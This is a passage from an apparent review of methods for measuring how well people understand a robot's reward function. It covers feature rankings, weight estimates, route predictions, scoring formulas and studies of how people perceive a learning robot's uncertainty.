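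Researchers disagree about whether open questions take more effort to answer than closed ones. *Open vs Closed-ended questions in attitudinal surveys* argues that answering freely reduces the mental burden on people and that open questions work well for measuring knowledge. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) warns that open questions can be more burdensome than short closed ones, so people may skip them or answer carelessly. The point about knowledge is relevant to direct probes because, unlike opinion polls, they have a right answer.

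A study can combine both formats by asking the open question first and showing the list afterwards. The two answers together give information that neither gives alone. The open question has to come first because people can't forget a list they have seen, and an online survey has to stop them from going back to edit their first answer.

| What the person writes | What they do with the list | Likely interpretation |
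|---|---|---|
| Mentions turns | Ranks turns correctly | Had noticed turns before seeing the list |
| Doesn't mention turns | Ranks turns correctly | Knew but left it out, or worked it out from the list |
| Mentions slopes | Can't rank slopes, which aren't listed | The list may be incomplete |
| Doesn't mention walls | Ticks walls, a decoy | The list probably suggested it |

Asking for a written answer before showing the list keeps the list from influencing that answer, and the list still gives every participant the same items to rank. Both objections still apply in part, because the list prompts people when they reach it, which leaves the second row ambiguous for any one person, and the researcher still has to code the text. Writing an answer may also influence the ranking that follows, because people like to be consistent. To test this, a researcher can give a random half of the participants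 only the list. If the two halves rank the features alike, the written question has not changed the rankings.

Combining the free-response and list scores would lose much of the benefit of asking both questions. Sanneman and Shah propose measuring how well someone understands the features by adding the two scores, each from 0 to 1. A person who scores 0.3 on the written answer and 0.9 on the list gets the same total, 1.2, as a person who scores 0.6 on both, even though only the first relied heavily on the list. Reporting the scores separately would show this difference and take no extra work.

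Asking the open question only in a pilot study takes less work. Schuman and Presser's experiments gave no strong support for the idea that open questions are better, but in a passage quoted by Rosenfeld Media they call dropping them altogether "a serious mistake". They recommend systematically comparing the open and closed forms when developing a new question on values and problems. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) concludes that researchers should start with open questions and test a lot.

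In a pilot for the delivery robot, 20 or 30 people could watch its routes and write down what they think it cares about. The researcher would build the list from their words, adding the real features that nobody mentioned and keeping common mistakes as decoys. The main study could then use only this list, except perhaps for a small random group who also write their own answers, to catch features that the pilot missed. If several people in that group mention slopes, the researcher can check whether the robot's reward function includes them.

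## Do direct answers match people's predictions of what the robot will do?

A carefully built list of features shows which ones people have noticed, but not whether they can predict where the robot will drive, which is what most people around a robot need to know. People can predict the right route even if their estimates of the weights are wrong, and can draw the wrong route even when shown the exact weights.

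### Different weights, same route

The two-feature delivery robot from earlier loses 1 point for each step and 3 for each mud patch. It takes a detour that adds two steps to avoid a single patch, but not one that adds four. Any mud penalty between 2 and 4 points produces both choices, so a person who thinks the penalty is 2.1 points predicts them as well as a person who knows that it is 3.

These two people would predict different routes in a scene with more mud. Suppose all three squares between the robot and its destination are muddy, and going round adds eight steps. The robot would lose 9 points by crossing the mud and 8 by taking the extra steps, so it goes round. The person who believes the penalty is 2.1 points per muddy square thinks crossing would lose only 6.3, so they expect the robot to drive straight through.

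The table shows what five different beliefs about the cost of a patch imply for the ranking question and for the three scenes.

| Believed cost of a patch, in steps | Ranks mud above steps? | One patch, 2 extra steps (robot goes round) | One patch, 4 extra steps (robot drives through) | Three patches, 8 extra steps (robot goes round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1.5 | yes | wrong | right | wrong |
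| 2.1 | yes | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | yes | right | right | right |
| 10 | yes | right | wrong | right |

Four of the five people give the correct ranking, but only one predicts every route. Believing that the mud cost is 1.5 gives the same ranking as believing it is 3, although a robot with a mud cost of 1.5 would drive through a patch that the real robot avoids. Someone who believes 0.9 ranks steps first and someone who believes 1.5 ranks mud first, yet they draw identical routes, because the routes in these scenes don't depend on whether a patch costs more or less than one step.

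Lee calls the set of weights that make a behaviour optimal its behaviour equivalence class. Such sets also occur outside grids. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe a robot moving freely round an obstacle. Many different weights make it pass as close to the obstacle as it can, and only a high enough weight on path length makes it switch to the other side.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, work out which reward functions count as equivalent for a tester's purposes. They start from the consistent reward set, which contains every reward function under which a behaviour is optimal. This set is too generous, because it includes a reward function that gives zero for everything. Under that function all routes are equally good, so the robot's actual route is among the best, but so is every other route. Brown and colleagues therefore define a narrower aligned reward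 set:

ARS(R) = {R′ : OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)}

OPT(R) is the set of all behaviours that are optimal under R. A reward function R′ belongs to the aligned set if every behaviour in OPT(R′) is also in OPT(R), where R is the true reward function. In the two scenes with a single patch, mud penalties of exactly 2 and exactly 4 belong to the consistent set but not to the aligned one. At a penalty of 2, the two-step detour and the straight route tie, so a robot that picked between them at random would sometimes drive through mud that the real robot avoids.

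Researchers could use the aligned set to score weight estimates, checking whether a guess falls in the range that leads to the right routes instead of measuring its distance from 3. In the single-patch scenes that range runs from 2 to 4, so 2.1 is right and 1.5 is wrong. However, the range depends on the scenes. Adding the scene with three patches and eight extra steps raises the lower end to 2.67, which makes 2.1 wrong, and adding a similar scene with ten extra steps lowers the upper end to 3.33.

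Brown and colleagues wanted to give people who test robots a short set of questions that would show whether any robot's values match the tester's. They prove that any one of four kinds of question is enough if the robot plans perfectly and its reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. The tester can ask for the robot's weights, the reward it gives to particular situations, the total reward it expects from a situation onwards, or its preferences between routes. For such a robot, direct answers and behavioural answers carry the same information. The proof assumes perfect planning, but people don't plan perfectly.

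### Knowing the weights and missing the route

In the scene with three patches, a person who knows both weights still has to notice the detour, count its steps, count the muddy squares and compare the totals. The robot's preferred route scores only one point higher than the alternative, so miscounting the detour by two steps can reverse the answer.

Sanneman and Shah warned in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people who understand every feature and weight may be unable to turn them into a plan. Lee's comparison of teaching methods supported this, since the group that had only the weights predicted routes worst.

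People who saw only the weights did not seem to notice the difficulty. On a five-point scale, they rated the usability of this way of learning 3.76, compared with 3.25 for the demonstrations and tests. The whole difference came from the skateboard robot, whose routes they predicted worst. Asking them directly what the robot values would also have missed the problem, because they could copy the weights from the screen.

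People also differ in how well they can work out behaviour from weights. Many of the practitioners in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* struggled to choose between reward functions without help, but three of the 11 chose correctly every time, and were faster than when they had an alignment score and a chart.

People who copy what they have seen can also predict the robot's behavior correctly but answer direct questions about its reward function wrongly. Lee's fullest teaching improved people's predictions but hardly changed how many could give the weights the right signs. Someone who has seen the robot go around a dozen single patches of mud can predict that it will go around a thirteenth without knowing how many extra steps it will take to avoid mud.

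When a study asks for both weights and routes, a researcher can tell which kind of mistake a person made by scoring the drawn route with the robot's weights and again with the person's own. Suppose two people both draw the straight line through three patches, which scores 1 point less than the best route under the robot's weights. One of them said that crossing a patch is as bad as taking 2.1 extra steps. The straight line is the best route under that person's weights, so they planned correctly from a wrong belief. The other person said 3 steps, which makes the straight line a mistake under their own weights too, so their planning was at fault.

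Lee's teaching software used only the learner's predicted routes to estimate the weights the learner had in mind. It kept a set of candidate weights and, after each prediction, raised the probability of those that fitted it. If a prediction contradicted nearly all the candidates, the software added new ones that fitted. A straight line through three mud patches would count as evidence that the learner considers crossing a patch no worse than taking 2.67 steps. The method is useful for choosing the next lesson, but if the learner overlooked a detour, it can lead to the wrong conclusion that the learner has a false belief about mud.

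### Scoring a drawn route

Regret, the reward lost by a route compared with the best one, depends on the scale of the reward function. Researchers who want to set it beside a ranking score need something that runs from 0 to 1. Sanneman and colleagues use the best-demonstration score:

BD = 1 − (R(best) − R(person)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

R(best) is the reward of the best possible route, R(person) is the reward of the route the person marked, and R(worst) is the reward of the worst possible route. The best route scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

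An earlier version, in Sanneman and Shah's 2021 paper, divided the regret by R(best) alone, which works if the best reward is positive. In the delivery robot's first scene, the best route earns −6 and the muddy one −7, so the muddy route would score 1 − (1/−6) = 1.17, more than the correct route's 1. Dividing by the gap between best and worst fixes this.

The newer formula also has a weakness. Its scores depend on the worst route the researcher allows, so the same wrong prediction can get very different scores. In the scene with three patches, the best route earns −12 and the straight line −13. If participants choose between only these two routes, the straight line is the worst and scores 0. If they may draw any route of up to 12 steps, the worst one goes back and forth in the mud, entering a muddy square 11 times and earning −12 − 33 = −45. The straight line then scores 1 − 1/33 = 0.97.

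Lee also considered dividing regret by the reward of the best route. A needless trip through mud adds 0.64 to regret wherever it happens, but after dividing, the figure was 0.60 on a short delivery and 0.43 on a longer one. Lee kept plain regret, reasoning that the person had misunderstood the robot equally badly both times. But Lee notes that a ten-minute detour matters more on a daily commute than on a five-hour journey, so dividing makes sense when the aim is to measure the practical effect of a wrong prediction.

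Marking each route only as right or wrong avoids these choices but loses information. Lee found no significant differences between the teaching methods with this measure, but did find them with regret.

### One kind of understanding or two?

Sanneman's factor analysis suggests that feature questions and behaviour questions measure different things, so researchers may not be able to use whichever is easier. The analysis covered four measures, including the feature-ranking and best-demonstration scores, and found two components. Feature alignment reflects knowledge of the features and weights, while policy alignment reflects agreement about behaviour. The analysis also appeared in a 2023 paper with Shah, *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*.

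Factor analysis also gives each measure a loading, which shows how strongly the measure is related to its component. If the components are independent, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in scores that the component accounts for, so a loading of 0.9 would mean 81% and one of 0.5 would mean 25%. Sanneman and colleagues report that the behaviour measures had weaker loadings than the feature measures, which they attribute to the extra work of turning a reward function into a route. Scores on route questions therefore depend more on other things, which could be planning skill, luck or the particular scene.

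The result supports reporting feature scores and behaviour scores separately. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah also proposed an overall score that adds the two, but this total hides the difference between a person who knows the weights but can't plan and a person who can plan but doesn't know the weights.

However, the two components do not prove that people have two kinds of understanding. Four measures are few to divide into two groups. The groups also differ in format, since people answer feature questions with words or numbers and behaviour questions with paths. The components may therefore reflect that some people are better with one format than the other. A stronger test would vary the format within each type of question, for example by asking some behaviour questions in words ("Will the robot go through the mud?").

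### Ranking and planning from the same heat map

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah then used one measure of each kind in the experiments on grids and colours whose ranking question appeared earlier. The experiments tested how the quality of an explanation affects understanding. The explanations were heat maps that simplified a reward function by grouping features and showing one value per group.

They measured the quality of a map by its distortion, the average squared error from using each group's value in place of the true rewards. Suppose four squares are worth 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. A map that groups the two good squares and the two bad ones shows 0.9 and −0.9, and its distortion is 0.01. A map that pairs 1 with −1 and 0.8 with −0.8 shows 0 everywhere, and its distortion is 0.82. Both maps have two groups, so they are equally simple, but only the first is useful for telling good squares from bad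 ones.

The researchers used the information bottleneck to make good and bad maps of equal complexity. This mathematical method finds the groupings that keep the most relevant information for a given amount of detail. The researchers applied it to the true rewards and to irrelevant quantities. In the grid, for example, some maps showed vertical strips based only on a square's horizontal position. The maps had between one and eight regions.

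Fifty-one people completed the grid survey and 47 the colour survey. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or left answers incomplete, which left 45 in each. Everyone saw one map for each of two reward functions, ranked the features and then marked the best path.

In the grid survey, one reward function decreased smoothly with distance from a single best square, and the other assigned rewards at random. In the colour survey, the features were colours from a standard chart, and the reward depended on how much blue each colour contained, either smoothly or in steps. The path task in that survey was to cross a separate grid while collecting colour samples. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the distortion of the map. A value of −1 would mean that the score fell with every increase in distortion.

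| Survey | Reward function | Ranking score | Best-demonstration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Random | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Grid | Smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Colours | Smooth | −0.47 | no significant correlation |
| Colours | Stepped | −0.40 | no significant correlation |

These figures are correlations between each score and the map, not between the two scores. But when three correlations come from the same people, any two of them limit the third, so the figures for the grids give a range for the correlation between the scores. It must have been between 0.42 and 0.80 with the smooth rewards, and between 0.16 and 0.97 with the random rewards. Both ranges are above zero, so people who ranked the squares better tended to mark better paths.

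Much of that agreement may come from the maps, since people who received a bad map were likely to do badly at both tasks. To learn whether knowing the weights helps people predict behaviour, researchers would need to compare people who saw the same map.

### Why the path scores followed the maps less closely

Sanneman and colleagues offer two reasons for the missing correlation in the colour survey. One is that some people with uninformative maps found the best path by luck, which is easy on a grid. For example, only six shortest paths lead to a goal two squares across and two down. The other is that people in the colour survey had to look up each sample's colour on a separate map and carry its value over to the path grid, whereas in the grid survey the heat map covered the same squares that the path crossed.

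Both reasons are plausible, but they don't explain why the ranking correlations in the colour survey were only about half as strong as in the grids, since ranking involves no path. The colour maps may have been harder to read, in which case neither task gave a clear picture of what people had learned from them.

A weaker correlation is also expected because different weights can produce the same best path. Distortion averages the errors over all 25 squares, while the best path depends on only a few. An error in a distant corner of the map would lower the ranking score of anyone who trusts the map but leave their path unchanged. Even a perfect planner's path scores would therefore follow distortion less closely than their ranking scores. Each person also marked only one path per reward function, so each path score depended on a single answer, which could be lucky or careless.

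A more serious worry is that the ranking score may track the maps so closely only because people read the map back to the researcher. A correlation of −0.97 leaves very little room for differences between people, which fits copying better than understanding. Coarse maps also limit the score that copying can earn. If tied squares add no orderings, a participant who faithfully copies a map with two regions of nearly equal size can get at most 156 of the 300 pairs right, for a score of 0.52. Five equal regions allow 0.83 and eight allow 0.91. A map with one region gives no order to copy, so the score is 0.

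But participants do not seem to have copied the map perfectly. Straight lines fitted to the results of both grids put the average ranking score at only 0.35 for a map without distortion, and the average best-demonstration score at 1.02. The maximum possible score is 1, so the lines are rough at that end. Still, 0.35 is far below what copying an accurate map would score and close to what a random ranking of a long list would score. Scores can be low throughout and still correlate strongly with distortion. Perhaps some people found 25 squares tedious to rank, or ranked by value when the question asked for the size of the reward regardless of its sign.

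The ranking scores are good evidence that better maps passed on more information, but weak evidence about what people had understood. A study could separate reading from understanding by hiding the map before the ranking question and then asking for paths between new pairs of squares. Participants in Lee's study had seen only routes, so they could not copy the weights and had to guess them. Just over half got all the signs right.

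### Recent studies that record weights and behaviour

The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 are about people designing a reward function, whereas in a direct probe, people are asked about one the robot already has. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 people tuned the reward weights of a simulated agent that had to land on a pad. All but one preferred dense rewards, which give feedback throughout the flight, to sparse ones. Their weights varied widely, especially for distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings. The study lists each person's weights beside the agent's rate of successful landings.

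Recording both the weights and the success rates is useful because very different weights can produce equally good flights. A researcher who had only the weights might conclude that the participants disagreed about how the agent should fly. Success rates alone don't distinguish a successful landing at a steep tilt from a level one.

Recent tests of explanations more often use only one kind of question. In 2025, Towers and colleagues asked participants only to identify the goal of an agent playing Ms. Pacman, so we can't tell from their results whether the participants who chose correctly could also have predicted how it would play.

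### Matching the question to its use

When an explanation states the weights, people should be tested on routes, because they could answer a direct question about the weights by copying the explanation. After an explanation made of routes, people may instead pass a prediction test by matching a new scene to one they remember. Lee's software reduced this risk during teaching by choosing test scenes that looked unlike the demonstrations and contained distracting objects. Asking people for the weights would be another check.

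A person teaching the robot needs to know its weights, not just their ranking. A teacher who knows only that the robot weights mud more heavily than steps can't tell whether the robot is already correct or gives mud half the weight it should. A weight estimate or a trade-off question ("How many extra steps would the robot take to avoid one patch?") shows whether the teacher has noticed the error. A teacher who says 2.5 when the true figure is 3 may need no correction if the robot will never meet more than one patch at a time.

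For someone who works beside the robot and needs to know where it will go, predicting what it will do in the scenes they actually meet is the better test. That test needs more than one scene. In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's simulations, the average correlation between the rewards a set of weights earned in two different situations was only 0.44 for the vehicle and 0.48 for the driving task. It was 0.80 for the arm serving drinks, so the number of scenes needed depends on the robot. Some driving scenes were so easy that nearly every set of weights did well in them, and almost everybody would pass a prediction test built on such scenes.

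Lee estimates a scene's difficulty in advance as the share of a person's possible beliefs that would lead to the right answer. Suppose a person is equally likely to believe any mud cost from 0 to 10 steps. They have an 80% chance of getting a scene right when avoiding one patch takes two extra steps, a 40% chance when avoiding one patch takes four, and a 73% chance when avoiding three patches takes eight. Only 13% of those beliefs get all three scenes right. In Lee's user studies, measures of this kind corresponded well with how people performed.

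An engineer who certifies a robot has to vouch for its behavior in places that no test has covered. Testing routes in familiar scenes is too narrow a basis for that, and knowing the weights helps only if the engineer can work out what they imply, by hand or with planning software. Well-chosen test scenes can help. Brown and colleagues show in theory that a tester who can build the test environments needs to watch a robot in only two of them to verify its alignment across an infinite family of others. The proof again assumes a perfect planner, so two scenes would not be enough to test a human engineer. But scenes where the candidate weights lead to different routes are useful for testing people too. For the delivery robot, these would be long rows of mud with detours that earn nearly the same total reward.

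## Can people tell which features a robot is still unsure about?

Ranking questions, weight estimates and route predictions all treat the robot's weights as fixed numbers. A robot that is still learning instead has a probability distribution over the sets of weights that fit its lessons. It is unsure about a feature if very different weights for that feature are still likely. A person can therefore know the robot's best guess, the average of the distribution, and be wrong about how sure the robot is of it.

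Suppose an engineer has fixed the delivery robot's step cost at 1 point, and the robot is learning the cost of mud from its owner. The owner's first two choices showed that a patch of mud costs between 2 and 4 points. If all values in that range are equally likely, the best guess is 3. A second robot has had many more lessons, which narrowed the cost to between 2.9 and 3.1, so its best guess is also 3.

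| Question | Robot with two lessons | Robot with many lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Which costs more, a step or a mud patch? | Mud patch | Mud patch |
| What is the robot's best guess at the cost of a mud patch? | 3 | 3 |
| Will it go round three patches if that takes eight extra steps? | Yes | Yes |
| Which step costs do its lessons and settings still allow? | Only 1 | Only 1 |
| Which mud costs do they still allow? | 2 to 4 | 2.9 to 3.1 |

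Only the last question distinguishes the two robots. An owner who knows that the first robot's best guess is 3, but wrongly thinks its range is narrow, will stop teaching too soon. If avoiding a patch is worth only 2.1 extra steps to this owner, the robot will take the long way round three patches when the owner wants it to drive through.

A researcher can score the range with the same overlap rule used for feature rankings, dividing the length that both ranges cover by the length that either covers. For the first robot, "2.5 to 3.5" scores 1/2 and "3 to 5" scores 1/3. Asking people to rate the robot's certainty from 1 to 5 is easier, but the right rating for mud is unclear. A safer test is whether the person rates the robot as more certain about the step cost than about the mud cost.

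Mirenzi and Admoni give an extreme case of a good guess based on little evidence. After a single well-aimed comparison, the average of the remaining weight vectors can point in exactly the right direction, although the comparison has ruled out only half of the possibilities. With two features, this best guess would have a cosine of 1 with the true weights, while the cosines of the individual remaining vectors would average only 0.64.

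The choice of unit also affects which feature looks uncertain. Suppose the robot knows only that a patch of mud is as bad as 2 to 4 steps. If the researcher rescales the weights to length one, the mud weight falls between −0.89 and −0.97 and the step weight between −0.45 and −0.24. The step weight now has the wider range, so it looks like the uncertain one. But the robot has yet to learn how many steps a patch is worth, and the question should be worded in those terms.

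### Watching the robot's best attempt

A single route shows only the robot's best guess. The two robots in the table take the same route past three patches, so an owner watching them cannot tell which one needs more lessons. *Robots That Know What to Ask* compared watching a robot's route with getting an explanation that names the uncertain feature.

To produce the explanation, software measures how much each feature varies between a person's demonstrations of carrying a mug across a table. If the mug stays upright every time but passes the laptop at 10 centimetres once and at 40 another time, the demonstrations give much better information about tilt than about distance from the laptop. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the software compares each variance with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either optimised that feature or ignored it. It then uses Bayes'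 rule to find the set of ignored features that best explains the variances.

The variance may be large because the person doesn't care about the laptop, or because they were too busy keeping the mug level to think about it. Their demonstrations look the same either way, so the robot asks for more demonstrations and names the feature.

The researchers chose the neglected feature themselves, so the study with people tested the request, not the detection. Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand. They knew from the start that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. Each person did two tasks under each of three conditions, for a total of 24 tasks per condition. The neglected feature was distance from a person in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. In the rollout condition, participants first watched the arm's own attempt.

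| Condition | Emphasised only the neglected feature | Emphasised it and others | Emphasised only others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Rollout | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Explanation naming the feature | 12 | 11 | 1 |

These counts show which features participants said they had emphasised in their own demonstrations. The researchers did not ask which feature the robot was unsure about, so the table shows people's beliefs about that only indirectly. Someone may realise that the robot needs help with the laptop but still concentrate on the mug for fear of spilling coffee.

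Even so, the rollout row is discouraging. People in that condition were told to focus on just what the robot seemed not to understand, yet they emphasised only the wrong features in 9 of 24 tasks and singled out the right one in only one task. People without guidance missed the feature less often, but probably because they tried to cover all four objectives. The high score after the explanation mostly shows that people had heard the sentence. A robot that states its doubts outright creates the same problem for a researcher. The learner in *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) produces sentences such as "I'm unsure if the Class is Color", and a person who has just read one can answer a question about uncertainty by repeating it.

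A rollout can also completely hide a gap in what the robot has learned. In the simulations, demonstrators who ignored the arm's height above the table often kept it at a good height anyway, as a side effect of attending to the other three features. A robot that learned from them could move well and still have little evidence about height. Five participants preferred the rollout, five the explanation and two no guidance.

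### Reading the robot's questions

When a robot asks its owner to choose between two routes, the question suggests that the robot is unsure about the features that differ between them and has learned the ones that stay the same. Habibian and colleagues used this idea to model how people interpret a robot's questions, so that a robot could avoid misleading ones like the dish-stacking question described at the start.

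The model summarises a robot's learning by its likely behaviour. For each feature, it takes the mean and the standard deviation over the best routes for all the weights that are still possible. Take the delivery robot with a mud cost between 2 and 4, facing three patches and an eight-step detour. Two thirds of that range favours the detour and one third favours driving through, so the robot would cross one patch on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The model then assumes that people expect questions to resemble this summary:

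P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here z is the summary of the robot's learning, and μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and standard deviation of the features in the question Q. A question that offers the muddy route and the detour has a mean of 1.5 patches and a standard deviation of 1.5, which is close to the summary. For a question that offers two clean routes, both values are 0. Counting only the mud feature, the first question is about 15 times as likely as the second under the model, so an observer who sees the first question should conclude that the robot is still unsure about mud.

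The summary describes behaviour, so rescaling the weights doesn't change it, but changing the scene does. If the robot can avoid a single patch of mud by taking two extra steps, every mud penalty between 2 and 4 leads to the detour. The standard deviation is then 0, and the robot looks certain even though its range of possible penalties is as wide as before.

In an online test of the model, 50 people watched videos of a robot arm asking about three preferences (its height, its distance from a ball, and whether it finished above a bowl) and rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot understood each. The robot was unsure about height alone or about both height and the ball. In both cases, people rated the preferences it was unsure about significantly lower than the others. A follow-up with 50 people found no significant difference between questions that varied both uncertain features at once and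 questions that varied one at a time. These results show that people can interpret questions designed to be revealing. They are weaker evidence about the questions robots normally ask, because the robot chose every question using the model under test.

A later experiment made that comparison in person, with ten people and a real robot arm that sorted cups onto shelves. The researchers rigged the task so that the arm never learned which cup to pick up, whatever people answered, which gave the direct probe a clear right answer. After twelve questions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot had learned the cup, the shelf and the position on the shelf. When the arm had chosen its questions to balance learning with revealing what it had learned, people correctly rated the cup as not learned and the other two as learned. When it had chosen questions only to gain information, all three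 ratings were near the middle of the scale.

Habibian and colleagues conclude that the purely informative questions misled people, but a rating near the middle could mean either that a person thought the robot had half learned the feature or that they couldn't tell. An "I can't tell" option would distinguish people with a false belief from people with no belief.

The same people also taught the arm to stack dishes and could stop when they thought it was ready, up to a limit of twelve questions. The arm was typically ready after two to four. People stopped after about six of the revealing questions, but answered all twelve of the purely informative ones. Stopping is a useful check on the ratings because people have to act on their belief about how settled the robot's learning is, but it doesn't show which feature they thought was missing.

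### Watching a robot learn from beginning to end

*Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied what observers infer when they see a whole learning process and can't intervene. In the first experiment, nine people watched a software agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. They thought aloud, prompted by questions such as "What do you think is going on in the brain of the agent?" From their 264 statements, the researchers identified four recurring themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns. Some comments were specific, such as one person's view that the agent had gathered a sense of "the second row being a bad row".

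The second experiment used less human-like characters and more structured questions. Thirty-four people watched videos of a cleaning robot crossing a room full of vases and a robot arm pushing a box of medicine across a table, each at an early, a middle and a late stage of training. After each video, they rated how far the robot had learned the task, as a percentage, and answered an open question on each theme.

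The percentages rose as the robots improved. Observers also thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm learned faster later, which matched the robots' actual progress. Comments about a lack of knowledge were common in the early videos but had almost disappeared by the last ones.

Observers can therefore see that a robot is still learning, but the study did not ask them to rate the vases, the dirt and the exit separately. Its robots were also learning how to earn a fixed reward, rather than what the reward should be. Such a robot bumps into things while it is unsure. A delivery robot that is unsure about the penalty for driving through mud can still drive smoothly along the route it thinks is best, so observers see no clumsy behavior.

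People may also think a robot is unsure about features that its reward function doesn't contain. One interviewee thought the agent on the lake wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. A survey that asks about each feature separately could include safety as a decoy to measure how common such beliefs are.

### Does asking about a feature change later teaching?

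Asking a teacher "How sure is the robot about the distance to the laptop?" also hints that the distance matters, much as the names on a feature list do. If the teacher then takes more care around the laptop, the question has changed the learning that the researcher wanted to measure. None of these studies compared teachers who answered such questions with teachers who didn't, so the evidence for this effect is indirect.

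The best evidence comes from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, where people clearly taught differently when the explanation named a feature. When it named distance from the person, people kept the mug about as far from the person as they did without guidance, but were much less consistent about everything else. The spread in their distances from the laptop was 3.4 times as large.

The spread for the named feature also grew. In the laptop task, it rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with the explanation. The researchers think people understood the explanation in two ways: some showed the robot a safe working distance from the laptop, and others kept the mug as far away as they could. People could read a question about the robot's uncertainty over "distance to the laptop" in the same two ways.

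The learned reward improved after an explanation only when the learning software assumed that the person had concentrated on the named feature. When the software treated all features alike, the reward got slightly worse, as it did in the other conditions. A researcher's question could therefore do harm without anyone noticing. If it makes a teacher concentrate on the laptop and the software doesn't account for this, the software may infer from the teacher's carelessness about the mug that the teacher doesn't mind spills.

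Asking a question probably influences teachers less than this study did, since its instructions also told people to focus on only what the robot didn't understand. The effect may also be different, because a probe that covers every feature could remind teachers of the ones they had neglected instead of drawing their attention to one.

Mirenzi and Admoni's 101 participants answered a probe of that kind. After each turn, they rated how much the robot had learned about the position of each object (the fork, the knife and the cup). When the robot reported on its learning, they also had to complete the sentence "The robot believes ..." before continuing. The published results don't include the ratings, so we can't tell whether people judged the robot's progress correctly. The rating task was the same in every condition, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between conditions. But it may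 have kept all three objects in people's minds and made everyone a better teacher than they would be at home.

Habibian and colleagues reduced this risk by asking for ratings only after the twelfth question, when the teaching was over. But everyone did the sorting task twice, so by the second round they knew which ratings to expect. A researcher who needs answers during teaching can ask a random half of the teachers then and the other half only at the end. Comparing how consistently the two halves demonstrate each feature would show how much the question changed the teaching.
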